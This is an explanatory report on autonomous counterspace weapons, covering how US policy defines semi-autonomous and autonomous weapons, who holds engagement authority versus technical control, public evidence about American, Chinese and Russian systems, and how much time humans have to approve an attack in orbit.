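# Autonomous weapons in space: who authorises an attack on a satellite, and how rules of engagement apply when a machine acts

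## What is a counterspace weapon, and when is one autonomous?

A counterspace weapon is any weapon used to deceive, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy a space system. A space system includes the satellite, the ground stations that command it and the radio links that carry its signals, so a truck-mounted transmitter that drowns out a satellite's broadcast is a counterspace weapon even though it stays on the ground. The term anti-satellite weapon (ASAT) is narrower, covering only weapons aimed at the satellite itself.

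Armed forces rely on satellites for navigation, communications, reconnaissance and warning of missile launches, which makes satellites attractive targets. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, an annual survey by a private foundation, covers 13 countries that are developing counterspace weapons. The report found only non-destructive kinds in use in current wars. Some counterspace weapons can do part of their work without a person approving each action. This complicates familiar military questions about who may order an attack, how far a senior commander can delegate that power, and what a permission given hours or weeks earlier covers when the machine acts. Most of the public evidence is American, and governments classify much of the policy.

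### What the weapons do

The decision to allow an attack depends heavily on whether the damage would last. A reversible effect ends when the attacker stops, whereas destruction is irreversible.

| Weapon | Where it sits | What it does | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched missile ("direct-ascent" ASAT) | On Earth until launch | Strikes the satellite or detonates close to it | No |
| Weapon satellite ("co-orbital" ASAT) | In orbit | Manoeuvres to the target, then rams it, pushes it off course, explodes nearby, or uses a jammer, laser or microwave beam | Depends on the method |
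| Laser | On Earth or in orbit | Dazzles a satellite's camera or damages its sensors | Dazzling yes, damage no |
| Jammer | On Earth or in orbit | Drowns a radio signal in noise | Yes |
| Cyberattack | On Earth, working through networks and data links | Interferes with a satellite's data, its commands or its ground computers | Either |

Reversibility often depends on how someone uses the weapon. A laser can blind a satellite temporarily or damage its sensors permanently (Gleason and Hays, 2020, *A Roadmap for Assessing Space Weapons*), so an order to "use the laser" doesn't specify whether the effect should be reversible. Jamming is more clearly reversible. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that the satellite uses, either against the uplink (Earth to satellite) or the downlink (satellite to Earth), and the link recovers when the noise stops. In spoofing, a related technique, the attacker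 sends a fake signal that the receiver accepts as real, according to *Electronic / Electromagnetic Counterspace Capabilities*, a lexicon entry from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. However, "reversible" refers only to the effect on the space system. If jamming prevents a satellite from passing on a warning, stopping the jammer doesn't undo the consequences.

Collisions and explosions leave debris that threatens all other satellites nearby, including those of neutral countries. Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian counterspace tests, 2,773 of them still in orbit.

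CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank) instead sorts the weapons into four groups: kinetic physical, non-kinetic physical, electronic and cyber. This puts a ramming satellite in the same group as a ground-launched missile, which is useful when the concern is debris but less useful when it is how close a weapon gets to its target before anyone has decided to attack. No scheme easily classifies equipment that has another main purpose. A space-based interceptor, meaning an armed satellite (or a weapon it releases) designed to hit missiles in flight, could also hit satellites. Secure World Foundation (2025) made this point about the interceptors proposed for Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence.

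### Two orbits

Low Earth orbit reaches up to about 2,000 km. A satellite there circles the planet in roughly an hour and a half to two hours, so any one ground station has it in view only briefly on each pass. Geostationary orbit is about 35,786 km above the equator. A satellite there appears to stand still in the sky because it travels from west to east at the rate the Earth turns, according to UNIDIR's *A Lexicon for Outer Space Security*. Many telecommunications and weather satellites use this orbit, and a single ground station can keep one in view all the time.

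A satellite's altitude also limits which weapons can reach it. In 2007, China used a ground-launched missile to destroy one of its own defunct weather satellites in low Earth orbit, and it has since developed that missile into an operational system for use against satellites in low orbits. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, American defence intelligence judges that China probably also intends to field anti-satellite weapons that can reach geostationary orbit.

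### A guard satellite

Suppose a state stations a guard satellite beside a valuable communications satellite in geostationary orbit. The guard carries a camera, thrusters and a laser. An unfamiliar satellite drifts towards the pair. The guard can move away, dazzle the approaching satellite's camera with the laser, or ram the satellite. Moving away does the approaching satellite no harm, dazzling harms it only while the laser is on, and ramming probably wrecks both satellites and may scatter debris through a shared orbit.

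The example is invented, but it has real counterparts. Japan, France, India and Germany are building or planning "bodyguard" satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites*. India became interested after a neighbouring country's satellite reportedly came within a kilometre of an Indian one in 2024. That year France joined a European Defence Fund project titled "Autonomous Space Situational Awareness Bodyguard Onboard Satellite", whose fact sheet describes a spacecraft that can "counteract with a robot or laser". The word "autonomous" in the title describes the situational awareness, and a satellite that detects threats by itself does not necessarily fire by itself.

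### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target. It breaks down into steps, and a designer can automate any of them while leaving the others to people. For the guard satellite they might run like this:

1. **Detect.** Software compares successive images and flags a point of light that has moved.
2. **Identify.** Software matches the object's brightness and path against a catalogue of known satellites, or an analyst on the ground does.
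3. **Decide.** A person or a program settles whether the stranger is a target, and whether to dazzle it, ram it or leave it alone.
4. **Aim.** The guard turns and keeps the laser on the stranger's camera while both satellites move. Hardly anyone would want to do this by hand.
5. **Fire.** An operator sends the command, or a timer or sensor reading triggers it.
6. **Assess.** Someone, or some program, checks whether the dazzling worked. If it didn't, the cycle returns to the third step, and it matters a lot whether a person is there the second time round.

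Under US policy, a weapon that automates five of the six steps in the sequence may still not count as autonomous, because the policy gives special weight to one step, the choice of target.

The software that makes the choice does not have to be on the satellite, either. It could run on a ground-station computer that combines telescope and radar data and sends the guard only a target and a time. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating such software, which fuses sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal seems sensible for space operations, because much of the information about an approaching satellite comes from sensors elsewhere, and inspecting only the guard would miss the software that picks the target.

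### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised, autonomous

Most people in this debate borrow their definitions from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The department, which now also uses the name Department of War, first issued the directive in 2012.

A **semi-autonomous weapon** is one meant to attack only the "individual targets or specific target groups" an operator has picked for it. The weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. The guard satellite is semi-autonomous if it shows the stranger to an operator, waits for the operator to select it as a target, and does everything else itself.

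An **autonomous weapon** is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" from its operator. The guard meets this definition if an operator switches it on in March and it picks out and dazzles an approaching satellite in May.

The directive defines an **operator-supervised autonomous weapon** as a type of autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, though people often treat it as a category between the others. The weapon selects the target and fires, while an operator watches and can stop it. To do so, the operator needs a radio link, which an enemy may be jamming.

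The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these categories to more popular phrases. A human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one, and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one. The match is a little rough, and there is no agreed international definition of the categories or the phrases. The primer also notes that, contrary to a common belief, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, though it requires a special review of some of them.

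Whether a weapon counts as autonomous has little to do with how sophisticated it is. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, was arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A far more sophisticated weapon is semi-autonomous if it waits for a human to pick the target.

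The wording leaves some hard cases, including what counts as a "specific target group". An operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad because it describes a class of target. Just Security discusses whether a drone swarm sent against a formation may hunt the tanks one by one if they scatter before the swarm arrives. A similar problem arises in orbit. If an operator marks the approaching satellite as a target and it then releases three smaller ones, it is far from obvious that the operator has selected those as well.

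Another difficulty is that the same machine may meet both main definitions. An autonomous weapon is defined by its ability to select targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon by its users' intention to aim it only at targets they have chosen. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly run a whole mission alone, yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final call on each target. The guard satellite could work the same way, with only a software setting determining its category. For purposes of review, the directive counts a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

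The directive covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so it can apply to a dazzling laser or a jammer. It does not cover cyber capabilities, so a program that chose a satellite's ground station and attacked it without human help would not be an autonomous weapon under this policy. These definitions may have changed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September.

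### Authority, control and responsibility

The directive requires weapons in every category it covers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase still lacks a clear definition. The Congressional Research Service reads it as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The phrase doesn't require manual control, and a commander can make those decisions well before the weapon fires.

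The phrase "human in the loop" covers several things that are worth separating. Suppose a colonel may order a guard satellite to dazzle another satellite but not to ram it. A sergeant sits at the console that sends the guard satellite its commands. The guard satellite dazzles an unidentified satellite, which turns out to be a commercial inspection craft with a right to be there.

The colonel had engagement authority, the power to order or permit an engagement, but only for dazzling. A more senior commander had delegated this authority within stated limits. The sergeant had technical control and could have sent the command to ram just as easily, but had no right to do so. If the guard was running in its autonomous mode, its software had immediate control and the sergeant had at most a stop button. Responsibility for the mistake is a separate question, and could fall on the colonel, the senior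 commander who set the limits, whoever approved a faulty catalogue of satellites, or the state itself. Having a human in the loop establishes only who had control, because the person at the console may have had no authority. A general can also have full authority but no control, if the satellite has lost its link.

American documents address authority, control and accountability in different places. A White House memorandum defines the chain of command as the succession of individuals through which authority, direction and control flow, and separately defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also makes commanders accountable, but in a passage about censorship, surveillance and civil liberties, which gives little guidance on a satellite dazzled by mistake. Directive 3000.09 is more relevant because it places duties of care on those who authorise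 or direct a weapon's use and those who operate it. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would go further by requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", along with records of how a system selected its targets.

All of these people work under rules of engagement (ROE), the directives that set out when and within what limits military units may use force. Standing ROE are always in effect and mainly cover self-defence. Commanders add supplemental ROE for particular missions.

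### When dodging looks like attacking

If the guard satellite only moves away, nobody has used a weapon, because evasion applies no force to a target. Directive 3000.09 does not cover an unarmed communications satellite that dodges by itself. An operator could reasonably let software handle evasion while keeping the laser under human command.

A satellite needs much the same equipment to avoid another object as to ram it: sensors that track the object, software that predicts its path, and thrusters. The United States has tested close-approach technology for inspection, servicing and missile defence. Secure World Foundation judges that the country could quickly turn this experience into a co-orbital weapon, although it has no acknowledged programme to do so.

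The direction of the manoeuvre also matters. A guard satellite that backs away from an approaching spacecraft is evading it, while one that moves between that spacecraft and the communications satellite is blocking it. If the approaching spacecraft can't turn in time, it will hit the guard, and the guard's software will have helped cause the collision. An engineer could permit only automatic manoeuvres that increase the guard's distance from every known object nearby. This would keep the guard's own behaviour harmless but leave the communications satellite unprotected.

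The stranger's owner would not know from it what the guard was about to do. Analysts already struggle to infer intentions from movement in geostationary orbit. In a study of 109 Chinese satellites there, CSIS found that about 86 per cent made no substantive manoeuvres, but it also identified 75 manoeuvres consistent with military or intelligence work, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Outside observers can establish little more than that. Gleason and Hays do not class satellites that closely track and examine others as weapons, but accept that such a satellite's behaviour may indicate hostile intent and that its owner could use it destructively.

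## Which counterspace weapons exist, and how much do they do without a human?

On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force Secretary, whose department includes the Space Force, told a conference in Maryland that the United States has "space control weapons" in orbit. No American official had acknowledged such weapons before. He described them as "capable of defending the joint force against hostile adversary action", the joint force being the American services fighting together. When the host asked for more detail, Meink said only that the phrase was "very well thought out", according to Smith (2026), in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*.

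Meink wouldn't tell reporters what the weapons can do, how many there are or whether anyone has tested them, according to Demarest's *There are American weapons in space* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026) adds that he did not disclose whether they are kinetic. The reports also differ slightly on who has the weapons. Albon's *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (2026) quotes Meink as saying that "the Space Force" has them, while Smith and Demarest have "the United States". The Space Force does not operate every American government satellite, so the difference could affect who gives the orders.

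The best public guess is that the weapons are jammers. Victoria Samson of Secure World Foundation suggested this to Smith, reasoning that Russia and China already have jammers in orbit and that jamming makes no debris. Two other clues weakly support this guess. In *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*, Dinner (2026) quotes the Space Force describing the weapons as a defence "against space-enabled attacks". That sounds like action against the satellites that help an enemy find ships and troops, which a jammer could do. And a month before the disclosure, General Stephen Whiting, who heads US Space Command, said that American forces need destructive weapons as well as jammers (Breaking Defense, 2026). He might not have said this if he already had plenty of destructive weapons in orbit, though he may simply have wanted more.

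No public source describes how autonomous these weapons are. Meink later promised "large numbers of highly autonomous systems", but he didn't connect the remark to the weapons in orbit and may have meant drone aircraft, which his department also buys. The disclosure could equally describe a jammer that an operator switches on for ten minutes or a satellite that chooses its own targets.

The reasons for the announcement don't settle the matter either. *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit* (Novelly, 2026) reports that General Douglas Schiess, the Space Force's new leader, attributed the announcement to Russian and Chinese advances. Samson thought it might be meant to deter, and worried that China and Russia would use it to justify their own programmes. On 1 December President Trump told reporters "We test weapons in space", which went further than Meink had on one point, but he gave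 no details.

### Jammers on the ground

More is public about the Space Force's ground-based jammers. The oldest, the Counter Communications System, is a large dish that became operational in its current form in 2020. Two newer, more mobile jammers, Meadowlands and the Remote Modular Terminal, were close to fielding in late 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Space Force to Use Three Jammers to Blunt Chinese Satellites* (2025). They are meant to jam Chinese and Russian reconnaissance satellites temporarily. The Space Force announced its acquisition of Meadowlands in June 2026, according to Diálogo Américas' *Advanced Capabilities Needed to Counter China-Russia Space Weapon Cooperation*.

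The Space Force plans to spread the new jammers around the world and sometimes operate them remotely. A crew that switches on a jammer on another continent still chooses the target and the moment, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous at most. Distance does create some pressure to automate, because one crew may have to look after several terminals and be tempted to let software tune them. The Space Force also has to decide beforehand what a terminal does if it loses contact during a mission, and it has not published its answer.

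The one vivid public description of an engagement, which Dinner quotes from the week of Meink's speech, is of an operator who "locked onto the target, optimized her weapon system and waged electromagnetic warfare". The quotation doesn't identify the weapon, and a service describing its own people has good reason to emphasise their role. The description is still some evidence that a human directs at least some jamming.

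Samson and Brett (2026) report in *The Counterspace Surge* that in January 2026 Iran spoofed the navigation signals that Starlink terminals depend on, which briefly cut off its own population's access to SpaceX's satellite internet service. They also count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia-Ukraine war between February 2022 and March 2025. One of their cases shows that human target selection can be poor. A pro-Russian group called for an attack on ICEYE, a Finnish company that supplies radar images to Ukraine, but published the web address of a European Space Agency site.

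### Satellites that approach other satellites

Inspection, refuelling and attack all begin with deliberate flight close to another spacecraft, which specialists call "rendezvous and proximity operations". Outside observers find autonomy hardest to judge during these operations, because telescopes and radars can track a satellite's path but cannot show whether a controller or an onboard computer steered it.

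The United States operates inspection satellites near geostationary orbit under a programme called GSSAP. Samson and Brett report that these satellites approached three Chinese satellites, TJS-15, TJS-16 and TJS-17, during the period covered by their latest survey. Britain and France each carried out their first coordinated approach with the United States in 2025. It is unclear from these accounts how much of the flying the satellites did by themselves.

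The American company True Anomaly calls Jackal, its small manoeuvring satellite, an "autonomous orbital vehicle" and sells it for close approach, inspection and training. The term describes how the craft flies but doesn't specify who chooses what it approaches. Jackal's flight record is also limited. True Anomaly launched the first two in March 2024 but could not get them to perform the planned approach.

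The Space Force chose Jackal for an exercise called Victus Haze, and the plan pairs it with a spacecraft from the launch company Rocket Lab. The exercise rehearses a response to an unfamiliar satellite. One craft acts as that satellite, and the other launches at short notice to inspect it. On 19 June 2026 a Rocket Lab rocket took off from New Zealand for the exercise less than 17 hours after the order, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That is very fast for a space launch, and it was possible because a rocket and a satellite were ready. People gave the order, and the quick launch is not evidence that the satellite can act alone once it arrives.

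### Chinese and Russian satellites

Chinese satellites have made some of the most intricate approaches on public record. Commercial trackers watched five of them move together in low Earth orbit less than a kilometre apart, with two coming within metres of each other. Kari Bingen, director of CSIS's Aerospace Security Project, described the episode in *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a CSIS panel discussion with Secure World Foundation. A Space Force general had called the manoeuvres "dogfighting". Samson objected to the word on the same panel, because satellites circling one another don't chase each other as aircraft do and because it implies a warlike purpose that nobody has established.

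Bingen assumed that such manoeuvres happen autonomously, with controllers hundreds of miles below. This is plausible, but the signal delay she mentioned as a reason is only a couple of milliseconds, far too short to matter. Gaps in contact between passes over a ground station are a better reason, though relay satellites can fill many of them. The distances suggest that controllers probably plan the manoeuvre and software on board keeps the satellites from colliding. That would automate steering and leave the choice of target to people.

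China's work in geostationary orbit is even weaker evidence of autonomy. In the second half of 2025 two satellites, SJ-21 and SJ-25, repeatedly docked and undocked, and Samson and Brett think one refuelled the other. That would be the first refuelling of its kind, and China has said nothing about it. Docking usually involves automatic control over the last few metres, but satellites in that orbit can stay in constant contact with the ground, so controllers could have watched every step and stopped the docking.

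The Russian cases are more menacing and need less autonomy. In early 2025 Russia launched three satellites, Kosmos 2581, 2582 and 2583, into low Earth orbit, where they made close approaches to each other. An object that emerged a month or two later also made close approaches. In May 2026 Clayton Swope, Bingen's deputy, pointed to a newer group of five satellites, launched that April. Four of them had just moved into the same orbital plane as an ICEYE satellite.

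Two satellites share a plane when their orbits have the same tilt to the equator and the same orientation around the Earth's axis. Moving into another satellite's plane takes a lot of fuel, but reaching that satellite afterwards takes little. Swope said he couldn't see how to interpret the move as anything but a threat, given ICEYE's support for Ukraine. Yet planners on the ground can work out such a move days in advance and upload the commands. The worrying part is the choice of neighbour, which a person presumably made.

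This evidence is biased because much of it comes from the US government and American tracking companies, which, according to Samson, readily discuss Russian and Chinese manoeuvres but say little about American ones. Samson could not tell how far the Chinese and Russian feats differ from what the United States can do. The basic public orbit data are also becoming less reliable, because they don't account for manoeuvres and satellites now manoeuvre far more often.

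### A weapon fired from orbit

China's first reported firing of a weapon from orbit took place in October 2026. Reuters first reported it on 1 December, citing anonymous sources, one of whom described a system able to hit another satellite with a missile or projectile. A Pentagon official confirmed that the department was aware of a test but gave no technical details (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*). Two sources told ABC News that the test happened in low Earth orbit in late October (*China tested space weapon in October*, 2026).

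Three days later Reuters gave a different account of the target, reporting that China had tried to shoot down a missile launched from Earth. On 5 December Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, spoke publicly of a Chinese space-based payload for "air and missile defense" and said that China had tried to disguise the test with a launch from the ground. Altman (2026), in *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*, treats the remarks as official confirmation of reports that a satellite called Shiyan-33 fired the weapon, but notes that the ground-launched missile may have been a target or only a cover. It is unclear whether the weapon worked.

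If it was an interceptor, it must have been partly automatic. A missile in flight moves too fast for someone on the ground to steer another object into it, so the weapon would have to find its target and correct its own course at the end. It could still count as semi-autonomous if a person had selected the target. A test is also easier than real use. If China launched both objects, its engineers knew where the target would be and when, and could have scheduled the shot. Success would show that the weapon can home in on a target, but not that it can select one.

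The American equivalents, the interceptors for Golden Dome, had reached flight-ready hardware by September, according to Meink.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency has warned that China could use lasers or similar weapons in orbit against satellites by the end of the decade (Altman, 2026, *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites*). It also judges that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Russia has reportedly already flown a dummy warhead on Cosmos 2553, launched in February 2022. Autonomy matters less for a nuclear weapon than for any other in this section, because a nuclear explosion in orbit doesn't select targets. Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test in space in 1962, destroyed nine of the 25 satellites then in orbit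 (Babin, Gensler and Hathaway, 2025, *The Anti-Satellite Threat*).

### Ninety-nine satellites against Starlink

Babin and colleagues also describe a Chinese simulation that often comes up in discussions of automated space warfare. Citing a January 2025 South China Morning Post article, they report that 99 Chinese satellites in the simulation could approach nearly 1,400 Starlink satellites within 12 hours. The simulated attackers had lasers, microwave devices and other instruments, and could conduct tracking, reconnaissance or other operations.

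The average is about 14 Starlink satellites for each Chinese one, or one every 51 minutes, which is little more than half an orbit. This suggests a series of brief passes, with little time spent alongside any one satellite.

The headline result is a count of approaches, and it does not show how many satellites a laser or microwave beam would have disabled during so short a pass. No spacecraft flew the plan. Babin and colleagues do not mention any attempt by the simulated Starlink satellites to escape, although real ones have thrusters and already dodge debris automatically. The result also has little bearing on autonomous engagement. Matching 99 satellites to 1,400 targets is too complex to do by hand, but software can do it on the ground beforehand and give the schedule to a commander for approval. The simulation is decent evidence that Chinese researchers have thought about attacking a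 large constellation with a small one, but it does little to show that China could do it.

### Software at the controls

Published experiments offer a clearer view of what software can do when it flies a spacecraft, though none of the following involved a weapon.

The experiment closest to combat took place in a video game. In *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program*, Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares (2025) gave a language model the controls of a simulated spacecraft. The model received the situation as text and replied with thrust commands. It came second in a public contest in which software has to manoeuvre against satellites that don't cooperate. In one of the contest's scenarios, a guard protects another spacecraft from an intruder. But the ranking only compares the model with the other entries, and the game supplied the positions and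 speeds that a real satellite would have to estimate from its sensors. The language models were also far weaker than current ones, so the result is a poor guide to the best that language models can do.

Two other experiments, inside the International Space Station, used Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot that flies around the cabin with fans. On 27 May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory let a neural network steer it. The network had learned by trial and error in simulations that varied the destination and the robot's distribution of mass. The researchers believe this was the first time such a system had controlled a free-flying robot in space. They set the destinations, and the software worked out how to get there.

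Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, used a neural network more cautiously, to propose a route that a conventional program then refined while enforcing the safety limits. This cut rounds of calculation by 60 per cent on routes that involved rotation, and by 50 per cent on routes around obstacles like those in the training data. The similarity to the training data matters for military use, since an opponent would try to present the software with something it had not seen in training.

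The experiments in orbit used Astrobee, which moves slowly through air with astronauts nearby, and nothing was trying to get away from it. The experiment with an opponent took place in simulation. Secret programmes may well have run one in orbit.

The table below grades the evidence for automation in each system, which is often much weaker than the evidence that the system exists. "Strong" means researchers published a test of the automated step, "moderate" means reporting based on official data describes that step, and "weak" means the claim of automation rests on a manufacturer's label or on inference by outsiders.

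| System | Automated steps | Remaining human step | Evidence for automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons in orbit | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None |
| US ground jammers | Undisclosed; crews can operate some remotely | Probably choosing the target and starting to jam | Moderate for remote operation, none for autonomy |
| Jackal (US) | Close-approach flying | Probably choosing what to approach | Weak: maker's label |
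| Chinese formations in low orbit | Probably keeping a safe distance | Probably planning the manoeuvre | Weak: inferred from distances |
| SJ-21 and SJ-25 (China) | Probably the final approach before docking | Probably supervision from the ground | Weak: inferred from usual practice |
| Weapon from Shiyan-33 (China) | Probably homing, if it was an interceptor | Probably choosing the target and ordering the shot | Weak: inferred from the speed of the target |
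| Kosmos satellites near ICEYE's (Russia) | None needed | Probably choosing the neighbour and planning the move | None |
| 99-satellite plan (China) | Probably matching satellites to targets | Unknown | Weak: second-hand, simulation only |
| Language-model pilot | Steering during a pursuit | Setting the task | Strong, but only in a game |
| Astrobee on the space station | Planning a route or steering | Setting the destination | Strong, but indoors and without an opponent |

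## How much time does a human have to decide?

Arguments for letting satellites act alone usually rest on the need for speed. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, published in The Space Review in June 2026, makes a bold version of this argument. In its scenario, another satellite unexpectedly approaches an American early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit, the family of 24-hour orbits that includes the geostationary one. The target has "mere seconds" to dodge or use a countermeasure. According to the essay, a "massive light-time delay" between the satellite and the ground makes real-time human control "physically impossible" at that moment, whereas on land, at sea and in the air a human can stay in the loop.

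### A quarter of a second

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, 299,792 km per second, so a signal takes about 0.12 seconds to cover the 35,786 km to geostationary orbit and 0.24 seconds for the round trip. *The Physics of Space Security* (Wright, Grego and Gronlund, 2005) rounds the round-trip time to 0.25 seconds and gives 0.003 seconds for a satellite at 500 km. A ground station at the edge of a geostationary satellite's view is farther from it, which increases the round trip to about 0.28 seconds. If the person deciding is on the other side of the world from that station, the signal takes at least another 0.07 seconds in each direction, which still keeps the total under half a second.

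An attacker approaching at 100 metres per second covers 24 metres in 0.24 seconds. That distance matters to someone steering by hand just before contact, but hardly matters to someone who only has to approve or refuse a shot.

The essay's argument about operator delay is stronger than its argument about light. Before sending a command, an operator has to see the threat on a screen, work out the geometry and get approval through the chain of command, which could easily take longer than the attack. Human decisions may therefore be too slow for some attacks at present, but it is wrong to call a timely response "physically impossible", because the delay depends on staff, software and procedure, which a military can change.

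### Where the time goes

A person can approve a shot in time only if this sum is shorter than the time until the attack does its harm:

*detection + tracking + identification + consultation + order + transmission + weapon action*

**Detection** can take a long time in geostationary orbit because objects there appear faint. *Space Debris and Nuclear Strategic Stability* (Dalal, Boley and Byers, 2024) reports that the American military tracks objects there with nine telescopes at three sites, and monitors anything smaller than a metre only sporadically. It adds that the weapon satellites known or suspected so far have been large enough to track. In low orbit, satellites regularly pass out of view of any one ground-based radar or telescope.

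To track a satellite, a cataloguing agency combines each new observation with earlier ones to estimate the orbit (Reesman and Wilson, 2020, of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the US government). If the satellite fires its thrusters between sightings, the old estimate is wrong and the agency has to find it again.

**Identification** means establishing whose satellite it is and what it is doing. If a satellite has already failed, identification also means establishing whether anyone attacked it, which may take far longer than the attack did. Dalal and colleagues consider a satellite that suddenly stops communicating. Observers could look for changes in brightness that show it is tumbling, a sign of a debris strike, but only at night, and they would then have to process the data. Radar imaging works at any hour. Laser ranging is quick only if the satellite carries reflectors.

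Consultation could take seconds or hours, depending on how senior the person with engagement authority is and whom that person has to ask. Issuing the order adds a little more time.

**Transmission** takes a fraction of a second if the satellite is in contact, but a satellite in low orbit often isn't. Wright and colleagues calculate that an observer on the ground sees one for roughly 10 minutes of its 90-minute orbit, so a controller with a single ground station who approves a shot just after the satellite sets must wait at least 80 minutes. For an order issued at a random moment, the average wait is about 36 minutes. The true average is longer, because the Earth turns and the next orbit may miss the station. More stations or relay satellites can close the gaps. The essay's example comes from geostationary orbit, where signals take longer to arrive but contact is unusually good because satellites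 don't have these gaps.

Weapon action includes turning, aiming and waiting for the effect. A satellite also needs time to dodge: if it changes its speed by 1 metre per second, it takes about 17 minutes to move a kilometre out of the way. A change of 10 metres per second cuts this to 100 seconds but uses ten times as much of the satellite's capacity to manoeuvre.

Software can shorten several of these steps and leave the person more time to decide. The risk is that the person then approves whatever the software presents. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* (2026) describes software that already settles "who sees, who talks, and who moves" in milliseconds, following rules that people wrote months earlier. If such software has pointed the telescopes at one satellite and ignored another, an operator may have ten minutes to decide but be considering the wrong satellite.

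### Three approaches

The time until contact is the distance divided by the closing speed. Suppose the guard satellite's operators notice an unknown spacecraft 50 km away, approaching at 10 metres per second. It will arrive in 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. At 100 metres per second it will arrive in 500 seconds, a little over 8 minutes.

If tracking takes two minutes, identification another two, giving and transmitting the order ten seconds, and turning and aiming the laser one minute, the other steps take 310 seconds in total. These numbers are invented, but they aren't absurd for a crew that is already alert. That leaves 78 minutes for consultation in the slow approach and about three in the faster one. Three minutes is enough to ask a commander who is already on the line, but probably not enough to find one who is asleep.

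Dividing distance by speed assumes a straight path, but a satellite's path in orbit curves. In geostationary orbit, an unknown satellite that set off directly towards a guard satellite ahead of it at 10 metres per second and then coasted would miss by about 18 km. It would have to correct its course on the way, giving the operators more chances to notice what it was doing.

The third approach happens in low orbit, where satellites travel at 7 to 8 km per second. Two satellites meeting nearly head-on approach each other at about 14 km per second, so they close a 1,000 km gap in 71 seconds. The preparation takes 310 seconds, more than four times as long, which leaves no time for a human to decide.

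That encounter cannot happen between ordinary geostationary satellites, because they all travel in the same direction. Dalal and colleagues put the highest collision speeds in that region at about 4 km per second. An attacker at that speed would take more than four minutes to cover 1,000 km. The target in the Space Review essay would have only ten seconds left if nobody noticed the attacker until it was 40 km away, or 1 km away if it were moving at 100 metres per second. Such a short warning would mostly be the result of detecting the attacker too late.

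The 71-second figure can understate the warning time. Satellites follow predictable paths, so operators with good tracking data can see a close pass coming long before it happens. Their concern is a late change of course. A satellite due to pass 10 km away would need a sideways push of about 140 metres per second to hit its target in the last 71 seconds. Reesman and Wilson put the entire manoeuvring capacity of a typical shoebox-sized satellite at no more than 100 metres per second. Half an hour earlier, a few metres per second could be enough. The decisive manoeuvre would therefore probably come well before the last minute, though possibly when no sensor was tracking the satellite.

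Reesman and Wilson conclude that fights between satellites would "likely unfold slowly", with operators on the ground in control. An attacker might spend weeks getting into position. They give a minimum of over five hours for a climb from low to geostationary orbit, but that assumes a fuel-efficient route. Wright and colleagues show that a weapon with more fuel could do it in an hour and a half.

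A satellite can take weeks to get close to its target, so an attack in orbit is unlike a fight between jets. But a projectile it fires at 100 metres per second from a kilometre away arrives in ten seconds. People have plenty of time to decide during the approach but little evidence of intent, and there may be no time left once the evidence is clear.

### Missiles, lasers and jammers

India's 2019 test provides the best public figure for how long a missile takes to hit a satellite in low orbit. The missile hit its target 168 seconds after launch, an official at India's defence research agency told Onmanorama (2019), an Indian news site. Janes, a defence publisher, gives the distance as about 300 km. In *Mission Shakti*, Sharma and Binuraj (2019) estimate that the missile and satellite approached each other at around 10 km per second.

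Early-warning satellites would easily detect such a launch. If they needed about 45 seconds to establish the missile's course, as they do for some long-range missiles, the target satellite's operators would have had roughly two minutes to decide. China's 2007 target was much higher, at 865 km, so the missile presumably took longer to reach it.

The speed argument assumes that a machine can use the seconds it saves to protect the satellite, but it may not be able to against a homing interceptor. A satellite dodging at 10 metres per second moves 1.2 km in two minutes. Wright and colleagues think a homing interceptor is likely to manoeuvre better than its target, so it could follow the satellite.

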